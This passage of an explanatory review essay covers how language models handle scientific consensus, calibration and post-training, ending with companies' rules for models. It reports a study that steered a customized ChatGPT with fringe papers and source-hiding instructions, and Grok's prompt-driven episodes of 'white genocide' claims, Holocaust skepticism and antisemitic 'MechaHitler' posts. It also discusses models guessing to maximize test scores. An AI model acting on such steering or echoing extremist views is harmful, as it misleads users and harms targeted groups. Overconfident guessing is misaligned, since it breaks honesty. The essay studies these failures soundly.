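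which is a probability of about 98.7%. The doubt should raise the model's confidence only if people were more likely to doubt true consensuses than false ones, which would be strange. So if Llama became more confident that humans are warming the climate because a user doubted it, it was miscalibrated either before or after.

A model can speak more firmly without being more confident. A doctor might just say "yes" to a patient who asks whether smoking causes cancer, but describe the evidence at length to one who says it doesn't. The doctor is equally sure both times, and the second patient needs more explanation. Counting firm phrases in a model's replies therefore can't show whether its confidence changed, but a researcher could find out by asking the model for a probability after each reply.

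Repeating the test with contested questions would also help. If Llama defended a guess about the minimum wage more firmly whenever a user doubted it, it would be reacting to disagreement rather than defending well-supported claims. Cheon's main results cover only questions with a scientific consensus, so they can't show which of these Llama is doing.

Knowledge of settled science can also affect how a model weighs conflicting evidence. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, gave models puzzles about 12 laboratories, some of which had accidentally swapped increases and decreases in their records. The models had to identify those laboratories by comparing experiments that two laboratories had both run. One solution satisfied 23 of 24 logical constraints, while another satisfied only 22 but made the results look more like familiar biology.

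Claude Opus 5 found the better-supported solution in 27% of 48 cases. Its success rate rose to 79% when the researchers rewrote the reports so that biology no longer favored the other solution, and to 96% when they stated the constraints directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, succeeding in 65% of cases with the misleading biology and 77% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

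By the rules of the puzzle Claude was wrong, because the prompt allowed for only one faulty comparison and its preferred solution needed two. In a real laboratory its choice might have been sensible, since if a record contradicts a dozen well-known results, someone has probably swapped the signs. Zeevi and colleagues accept that following the constraints isn't always better science. A model still needs to notice when evidence conflicts with what it expects, and Claude could do so with help. When prompted to put the evidence in formal terms and told that two laboratories had run each experiment, it found the better-supported solution in 92% of cases.

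### Fringe physics

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) examined how models handle papers that most physicists would ignore. They built two customized versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead back to the archive.

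Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, the standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the customized version 1.4. For example, the standard version reported no known relationship between the fine-structure constant and the Madelung constant, which describes crystals, but the customized one presented an exact formula. The physicists regard any link between the constants as a coincidence. Collins and colleagues note that the non-physicists on the team could not have told which answers were wrong.

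This shows how easily someone can steer a model, but it doesn't test the model's own judgment. A physicist told to answer from the same ten papers would also have written nonsense. The danger is to users who don't know about the instructions. Preparing the papers took about ten hours per subject and didn't require retraining the model.

The standard version's answers are more relevant to whether models recognize a consensus, and they mostly agreed with the physicists. Collins and colleagues think this is because mainstream science dominates technical writing on the internet, not because models can judge which sources deserve trust. If they are right, a model might follow a fringe view on a subject where fringe writers had written more than scientists. Their experiment can't show this, because it compared a model told to trust fringe papers with one given none.

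Models did worse on a less familiar problem. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up the discovery of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun, orbiting a black hole. Physicists think neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the models objected. The others may have known the limit and done as the user asked anyway, as models often do when a request contains a false claim.

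One of the questions about the fine-structure constant was whether a deeper law of physics can explain it. This is an open question, and the physicists' own answer was "we don't know yet". ChatGPT answered that nobody had explained it so far, but that a deeper theory probably could. The two physicists gave this answer ten and six out of ten. The lower score may be due to the word "probably", which turns an open question into a mild prediction.

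### The case for a third verdict

A model that can only call a claim true or false cannot answer an open question accurately. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about systems that check scientific claims against published research. Papers report different results depending on their methods, and a system with two verdicts will misclassify claims when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. They therefore allow a third verdict, "uncertain", for cases where relevant evidence exists but doesn't resolve the claim.

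Their definition of "refute" is less helpful. It covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which a thorough search finds no support. Ai and colleagues explain that the verdict means only that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim. But most readers would take "refuted" to mean false, and a new, untested claim would get the same label as one that experiments have ruled out. Grok 4.1 may have made the same mistake with economics.

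A fact-checking system that treats missing evidence as evidence against a claim will reject many true claims, especially obscure ones. A shallow search makes this mistake more likely. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 molecular biology claims from five retrieved summaries of papers, it agreed with expert databases only 52% of the time and chose "refute" too often.

Ai and colleagues tested several systems on 718 claims, such as that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. Experts had already settled every claim, so "uncertain" was never the correct answer. The test therefore can't show whether the systems would use that verdict for questions that really are unresolved. It also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, which matters a great deal when a system knows little. On 85 claims about nuclear physics, without access to any papers, two models behaved very differently:

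| | Right | Wrong | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | about 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 62% | 7% |

Gemini beats Claude 31 to 5 if we count only right answers. If we also subtract a point for each wrong answer, Claude scores 5 and Gemini scores −31. Developers who use the first method will encourage their models to guess.

Claude's uncertainty came mostly from lacking evidence that already existed, rather than from unsettled science. Ai and colleagues also used the same model in ProClaim, a program that searches for papers and records the relevant facts from each. On the same nuclear claims, ProClaim was right 52% of the time and answered "uncertain" 36% of the time, so about 81% of its definite answers were right.

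A verdict of "uncertain" can therefore mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. A user may find the answer elsewhere in the first case, but probably not in the second. The economists' panel roughly separates the two by offering both "Uncertain" and "No opinion", and models could do the same. They should call a question unresolved only after finding evidence that conflicts or falls short. Otherwise, they would make settled questions sound open whenever they hadn't found the right paper.

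### Do models spread expert opinion?

If models usually repeat what most experts think, their popularity could bring public opinion closer to expert opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He claimed that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits the essay with the word "technocratising".

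According to the news site Hvylya, Williams argues that social media rewarded division and negativity, while companies build models to give accurate and balanced answers. Williams calls the idea highly speculative and bases it largely on personal experience with the models. In another article, Hvylya reports that Williams acknowledges two risks: experts are often biased and wrong, and people may end up with a narrower range of views.

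Many people already ask models whether claims are true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 requests in English, made between February and September 2025, for the AI tools Grok or Perplexity to check posts on the social network X. Most were about politics, economics and current events. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

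The answers were informative but inconsistent. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did about as well as the humans. When posts are this hard to classify, a confident "true" or "false" from a person or a model will often be too strong.

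*@Grok Is This True?* also reports the best evidence that such answers change minds. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the models' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' responses depended on their politics when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A model can spread expert opinion only to people who trust the model, and that trust may come to depend on which party they support.

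UnHerd describes another test of the idea, in which the journalist John Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users discussing politics with several chatbots. He gave half of the simulated users beliefs taken from surveys, and concluded that the chatbots moved opinion toward moderate positions that experts favor. Because no people took part, the experiment shows how models respond to each other's arguments, and real people may be more stubborn.

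The study of economists partly supports Williams, since most of the models matched the panel's most common view more often than individual economists did. But matching the most common view is also a problem on contested questions, where the models agree with each other about twice as often as economists do. Gürdal and Torul also found smaller biases in whose opinions the models reflect. All 15 models matched American economists more often than European ones, and most were slightly more likely to match a Nobel laureate than another panel member. If 40% of economists hold one view and the rest are split between two others, a model that always gives the 40% view repeats an expert opinion but hides the disagreement. It would represent the profession better by reporting how economists are divided.

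## What does post-training do to a model's confidence?

A model can agree with most experts and still misjudge how likely its answer is to be correct. Post-training might cause this problem even while it removes popular falsehoods. If it also makes the model more confident about everything, the model will state its remaining errors and its guesses about contested questions more firmly.

### Expected calibration error and temperature

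Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For $N$ answers in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

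where $\text{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a group and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence. Here is an invented model that has answered 100 questions. The last two columns show the effect of a correction described below.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Corrected confidence | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 81% | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 63% | 7 points |
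| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 points | 53% | 2 points |

Before the correction, the ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 percentage points. This model got 72 of the 100 questions right, so it could have reached an ECE of zero by assigning 72% confidence to every answer, much as Brier's forecaster always gave the same chance of rain.

The correction in the table is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one number, the temperature $T$. It turns each confidence $c$ into odds and raises them to the power $1/T$ to get the new confidence $\hat c$:

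$$\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}.$$

The table uses a temperature of 2, which means taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or a confidence of 81%. Temperatures above 1 move every confidence toward 50%, and temperatures below 1 move it away. In the example, the ECE falls from 9 points to about 3, although calibration gets slightly worse in the two less confident groups.

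When a model chooses among several options, researchers apply the temperature to its score for each option. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model still gives the same answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single fitted temperature cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8 points to 1.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. This kind of miscalibration is therefore easy to repair when a developer can fit the temperature on similar questions with known answers.

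### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D can serve as its confidence in each option. A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence, and it might write "80%" or "fairly high".

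Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so they rely on what the model states and how much it hedges.

Whether a post-trained model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated seems to depend on the test. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the opposite for six post-trained models on MMLU, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 61 points for stated percentages and 22 for token probabilities. The method explains part of this gap. Token probabilities for the four options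 must add up to 100%, but the researchers asked about each option separately, so a model could say "90%" for all four.

### Before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known example of post-training harming calibration. Before post-training, GPT-4's token probabilities on part of MMLU closely matched how often its answers were right, but afterwards they matched much less well.

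Theory gives good reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. Pretraining penalizes a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, using natural logarithms, and one that gives it 70% has a penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. So training pushes the model toward the true frequency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. If scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would reduce its penalty, its training is not finished, so a well-trained model should have little miscalibration of this kind.

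Reinforcement learning often has a different goal. Suppose the model can't tell apart a group of questions, where A is now the right answer to 70% and B to the other 30%, and each right answer earns one point. A model that always answers A earns 0.70 points on average. One that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns only 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time. The rats that always bet on the green light in Zagzebski's example did well for the same reason. After such training, a high probability indicates which answer the model will give, but it need not match the chance that the answer is right.

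*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, and its results fit this account. The original model and a version trained on example dialogues were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained to prefer the better of two answers was significantly miscalibrated. Of these two kinds of further training, only imitating dialogues uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. The comparison covers only one family of models, and developers' methods vary.

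Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the chat format might be responsible instead. Post-trained models usually receive their input as a conversation with marked user and assistant turns, and they may then be more likely to start a reply with "Sure" than with "B". So the researchers also gave the post-trained models plain text, as if they were base models (models that have had only pretraining). The table shows the ECE of their token probabilities on MMLU, in percentage points.

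| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Average of six models | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Post-training caused most of the increase, and the chat format added a little. The models' average accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%, even as their confidence became less reliable. The loss of reliability varied widely between models, which suggests that it depends a good deal on how each developer does post-training.

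Luo and colleagues examined models' internal processing to find the cause. When a model gave the same answer before and after post-training, this processing had changed little, but the model's final confidence had risen. When the answers differed, the two versions' processing diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. They used this finding to fit a temperature without an answer key, by comparing the post-trained model with its better-calibrated base model. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE to 2.9 points, nearly as low as fitting with an answer key did.

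Evidence about the newest commercial models is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Confidence in one's own answers

The small effect of the chat format led Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to ask whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer seems to be its own. They put the same possible answer to a question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Both versions used the chat format, so the format couldn't explain a difference in confidence.

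Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, their confidence rose by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated it as a percentage and 27 when they gave verbal ratings such as "high". It rose by 16 points when measured as the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed increases of 8 to 22 points. Some models showed little increase when asked for a percentage, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose confidence rose by less than 2 points.

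Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer it gave as well grounded. In their experiment, the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, and confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike. Higher confidence would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, since its choices are right more often than random options, but here the researchers had supplied it. The request for a percentage also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect.

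This can coexist with sycophancy. Sycophancy should make a model more confident in the user's answer, but the user in this experiment only presented an answer and did not claim to believe it. A model could easily give too much weight to its own earlier answers and also give in when a user objects.

An easy way to reduce the bias is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. This usually improved calibration, but the models were still too confident. With answers in a user message, a model's confidence in all four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, compared with between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn.

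### When post-training seems to help

Post-training doesn't always raise the measured calibration error. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models on true and false statements in eight languages. They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about a statement, and that probability divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Their own measure compares the probability the model assigns to the statement's text after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true" with the probability it assigns after an introduction that calls the statement false.

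The table shows results without the chat format. Discernment here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Discernment, base | Discernment, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 20 points | 32 points | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Share of "true" against "false" | 18 points | 20 points | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Comparison of two introductions | 14 points | 12 points | 0.74 | 0.68 |

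Calibration improved slightly by Srey and colleagues' own measure, but discernment got worse by every measure. The worse discernment may even have caused the improvement in calibration. Half the statements were true, so a model that assigned 50% to all of them would have had an ECE of zero. Confidences that stay close to 50% become better calibrated if the model gets worse at telling true statements from false ones. The Brier scores support this reading, since they were about 0.24 both before and after post-training, close to the 0.25 that a model would have scored by assigning 50% to every statement.

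Laubrock found that post-training helped models use their internal information about truth when answering. Srey and colleagues measured something narrower, which is how well certain probabilities separate true statements from false ones. Their result doesn't mean that post-training destroyed what the models knew.

### Why a model guesses

Models often give a definite answer when "I don't know" would be better. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers attribute such answers to the way developers score models.

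Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, which beats admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a fair answer containing false details.

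They propose that each question state how confident a model should be before answering. If that level is $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a level of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average if it answered, so it should say that it doesn't know. Stating the level matters because a model can't otherwise tell how cautious the examiner wants it to be. Kalai and colleagues want the popular tests to adopt this rule, since developers who compete on those tests have little reason to care about a separate test of honesty.

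The argument is convincing about guessing, but it explains less about overconfidence. A model could guess a birthday and add that it is probably wrong, and an ordinary test would give it the same score as a model that sounded certain, so the scoring doesn't explain why models sound certain. One possible reason is that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often favor confident answers whether or not they are right. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found this in work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite.

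Kalai and colleagues also did not test their explanation by training models under different scoring rules. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The proof shows what a model that maximizes its test score would do. How far real models behave that way depends on how closely their training resembles the tests.

### What is different about misconceptions?

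A base model's good calibration may not extend to popular falsehoods. Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to what people write. If 80% of the texts that mention a broken mirror go on to predict bad luck, a model that gives this continuation an 80% probability is calibrated as a predictor of text but far too confident in a superstition. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that the training text contains no errors. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on MMLU, which mostly tests academic knowledge, so the result may not apply to myths.

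For the same reason, using a base model to calibrate a post-trained model could work poorly on popular falsehoods. But Luo and colleagues report that their method, which does this, reduced calibration error on TruthfulQA for both models they tried.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) compared how 11 post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters handled misconceptions, using TruthfulQA, and ordinary school science questions, using ARC-Challenge. The models answered each question and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The version of TruthfulQA used always listed the right answer first, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Shen then fitted a separate temperature for each model on each test.

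| | Right | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 88% | 4 points | 0.97 | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69% | 21 points | 8.94 | 8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B, science | 73% | 22 points | 3.24 | 4 points |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 41% | 54 points | 57.8 | 10 points |

Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on science questions (a temperature of 0.97) and a very large one on TruthfulQA (8.94), so no single temperature could suit both. Using 0.97 everywhere would leave a stated confidence of 95% at 95% on questions about misconceptions, where the model is right only 69% of the time. Using 8.94 everywhere would lower that 95% to 58% on science questions that it gets right 88% of the time. This would be overcorrection, because a change meant to reduce the model's confidence in myths would also reduce its confidence in sound science.

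This happened because the models' stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, even when most of the answers were wrong. A smaller version of Qwen, with 3 billion parameters, got 75% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 23 points, about the same as the larger version's on TruthfulQA. So misconceptions may not produce a special kind of overconfidence. Models often get questions about them wrong without lowering their confidence, and a weaker model does the same on science questions.

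There is also no single correct temperature for misconceptions. Shen compared three ways of fitting temperatures, leaving out the cases that no temperature could fix. One temperature for everything gave an average ECE of 15.7 points, one for each test gave 15.5, and one for each model on each test gave 7.2. To get that last improvement, a developer would have to know both how the model behaves and what kind of question a user is asking, and users don't say when their questions involve misconceptions.

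Adjusting the temperature alone could not fix calibration in some cases. Raising the temperature moves a confidence of 95% toward 50% but never below it. If a model's confidence is always above 50% but it is right only 24% of the time, its ECE will be at least 26 points at any temperature. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test came very close to such a limit. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the odds up or down, worked much better in those cases.

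Both methods leave a model's answers in the same order of confidence, so neither makes it better at recognizing its mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence poorly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones on both tests, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58. After a good correction, it might report 69% confidence on nearly every misconception, so a user couldn't tell which answers to check.

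Shen tested only small models and not their base versions, so the results can't show how much of this overconfidence post-training caused. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the bias toward a model's own answers also occurs on TruthfulQA, where it raised confidence by 8 to 11 points on average.

### Training for truthfulness in particular

None of these studies measured calibration before and after training aimed specifically at truthfulness. OpenAI came close, reporting that GPT-4's post-training greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA and harmed its calibration. But OpenAI measured the two changes on different questions, and the training had many other aims. OpenAI also did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

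Srey and colleagues trained two small models to judge facts better. They adjusted the models' assessments of German and Hindi statements to match the models' more reliable assessments of the same statements in English. One model's discernment in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, but the researchers do not report its calibration afterwards.

Theory doesn't settle what such training would do either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which avoids certain errors can't be calibrated in their sense, which is about how well it matches its training text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that said "I don't know" about obscure birthdays would match the text less well, but its confidence would be more useful to anyone who asked. So the proof gives no reason to think that training for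 truthfulness must make stated confidence misleading.

The experiment suggested earlier, in which one copy of a model learns only to reject popular falsehoods, could also measure calibration. The researchers would need to calculate ECE separately for true and false claims, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 popular claims, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. Its overall ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 30 points too low on every truth and 70 points too high on every falsehood. The overall figure would not reveal either the overcorrection or the myths that remain.

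### Scoring confidence without an answer key

These measurements do not cover contested questions either, because those have no answer key. The standard measures all need one, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain. MMLU, TruthfulQA and the sets of true and false statements all come with an answer key.

Expert opinion can't simply serve as an answer key. If 60% of economists agree with a claim, the claim doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being true, because they may share a source of error or some may know much more than others. A researcher could instead ask a model what share of economists would agree, and compare its answer with a survey such as the Clark Center's. This question has a right answer, but it tests the model's knowledge of economists rather than its assessment of the evidence.

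Researchers can score some forecasts, such as those of next year's inflation, once the outcome is known, as with Goldman's eclipse. Waiting won't help with questions where people disagree more about values than about facts.

A researcher can detect some overconfidence even without knowing the answer, by checking whether a model's confidences are consistent. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, exactly one of which must be right, and a model's confidences in them add up to $S$. The average confidence is $S/k$ and the share of right answers is $1/k$, so over many such questions

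$$\text{ECE} \ge \frac{|S - 1|}{k},$$

where $S$ is now the average total. If a model gives 90% to the claim that a policy will reduce employment and 90% to the claim that it won't, then $S$ is 1.8 and its calibration error is at least 40 points, whichever claim is true. The totals of 198% to 315% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for four options imply errors of at least 25 to 54 points, before anyone looks at the answer key.

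This check works on contested questions, but it can't catch every mistake. A model that gives 95% to one side of an open question and 5% to the other is consistent but may still be far too confident. To criticize that confidence, someone has to argue that the evidence doesn't support it.

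## What should a model say when evidence and official positions diverge?

When someone asks whether a vaccine is safe, a model will usually be right if it repeats what public health agencies say, because the agencies usually have good evidence. But an agency can take a position that the research doesn't support. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published rules that affect what their models should say when that happens.

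### Three sets of rules

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a document describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, to help train the model. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

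None of this is a reason for Claude to distrust official bodies. Their positions are often strong evidence, so a calibrated model would agree with most of them. Doubting a health agency because it is official would be as miscalibrated as never doubting it.

In the same document, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that nudging them toward its opinions could make everyone's views more alike. This is compatible with the first rule, since they add that Claude can still share its views and say that some things are false. A doctor can likewise tell a patient that a treatment doesn't work without campaigning against it. On political and social topics, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so it first has to judge whether there is one.

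Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. It also warns that Claude's answers may not follow the constitution, so the rules are evidence of what Anthropic intends rather than of what Claude does.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, by emphasizing the positions with the strongest scientific support. If there are several significant views, a model should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If no opposing view is valid, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user.

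Acceptance of a claim and evidence for it usually go together, and the rule is hard to apply when they don't. One of OpenAI's examples suggests that a model should follow the evidence on matters of fact. If asked about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 and mention that China censors discussion of them, without giving extra weight to the Chinese government's silence. But that case is fairly easy, because few people outside China would expect a model to defer to the censors.

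OpenAI lets developers and users override the default of objectivity, so a company can, for instance, build a chatbot that argues against affirmative action. But OpenAI says that third-party customization within ChatGPT must not introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision groups the rules under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand things for themselves.

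In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the approach to objectivity has probably survived, although particular sentences may have changed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The flat Earth example has the same weakness, because official bodies and the evidence agree about it.

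An earlier OpenAI update may matter as much here. On August 18, 2026, the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. For example, a user might ask how to protect a child from autism caused by vaccines and cite a government website as the reason for asking.

xAI's published rules for Grok are much shorter. They are mostly system prompts, which xAI began to publish in May 2025. In the first published prompt for Grok's replies on X, xAI described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July 2025 xAI added that Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and look for sources representing all parties. Grok also should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

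These lines are defensible if read literally. Nobody should defer blindly, and a well-substantiated claim is worth stating even if it offends people. But the lines warn Grok only against believing mainstream sources too readily. Anthropic instead asks for confidence that matches the evidence, and a model can fail at that by being too confident or too doubtful. A one-sided warning seems more likely to change how readily a model doubts mainstream sources than how well it can tell when they are wrong. System prompts had a similar effect in the experiments on refusing unsafe requests, where they changed the model's threshold for refusing rather than its ability to tell which requests were unsafe.

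### What happened to Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the added text. It promised to publish its prompts from then on, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

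If xAI's explanation is right, this episode had little to do with general distrust of authority. Somebody had told Grok what to say on one subject, and Grok repeated it in conversations about other subjects.

That same week, Grok gave an answer that looks much more like contrarianism. According to *Rolling Stone* and *TechCrunch*, the answer cited mainstream sources' figure of about six million Jews murdered by the Nazis, then expressed skepticism about it on the grounds that numbers can be manipulated for political narratives. Historians base the figure on sources including census data, deportation lists and the Nazis' own records, and Grok's answer included no evidence against any of them.

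A later reply from Grok attributed this answer to the unauthorized change. A model's account of its own malfunction is weak evidence, because the model usually has no record of the prompts used in other conversations. The instruction to be extremely skeptical of mainstream sources is another possible cause. A researcher could test this by giving the same model the same question many times, with and without the instruction.

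In the second episode, which began on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI had added the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims about two days earlier, and many reporters connected them with Grok's behavior. On July 8, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and began deleting posts.

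On July 12 xAI apologized and gave a different cause. It said an update to code that feeds instructions to the bot had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, the old instructions led Grok to echo extremist views from other posts in the same thread, and the underlying language model was not the cause.

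On this account, the July episode was closer to sycophancy than to contrarianism, because Grok agreed too readily with the people it was replying to. Outsiders can't inspect the code, so they can't confirm the explanation or rule out that the published lines contributed. Training probably mattered too, since a different model might have ignored the same instructions.

A model that doesn't defer to mainstream authority can still defer to someone else. In the days before the apology, users had also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering controversial questions. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so had looked for what xAI or Musk thought. The company then told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

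### The vaccine page

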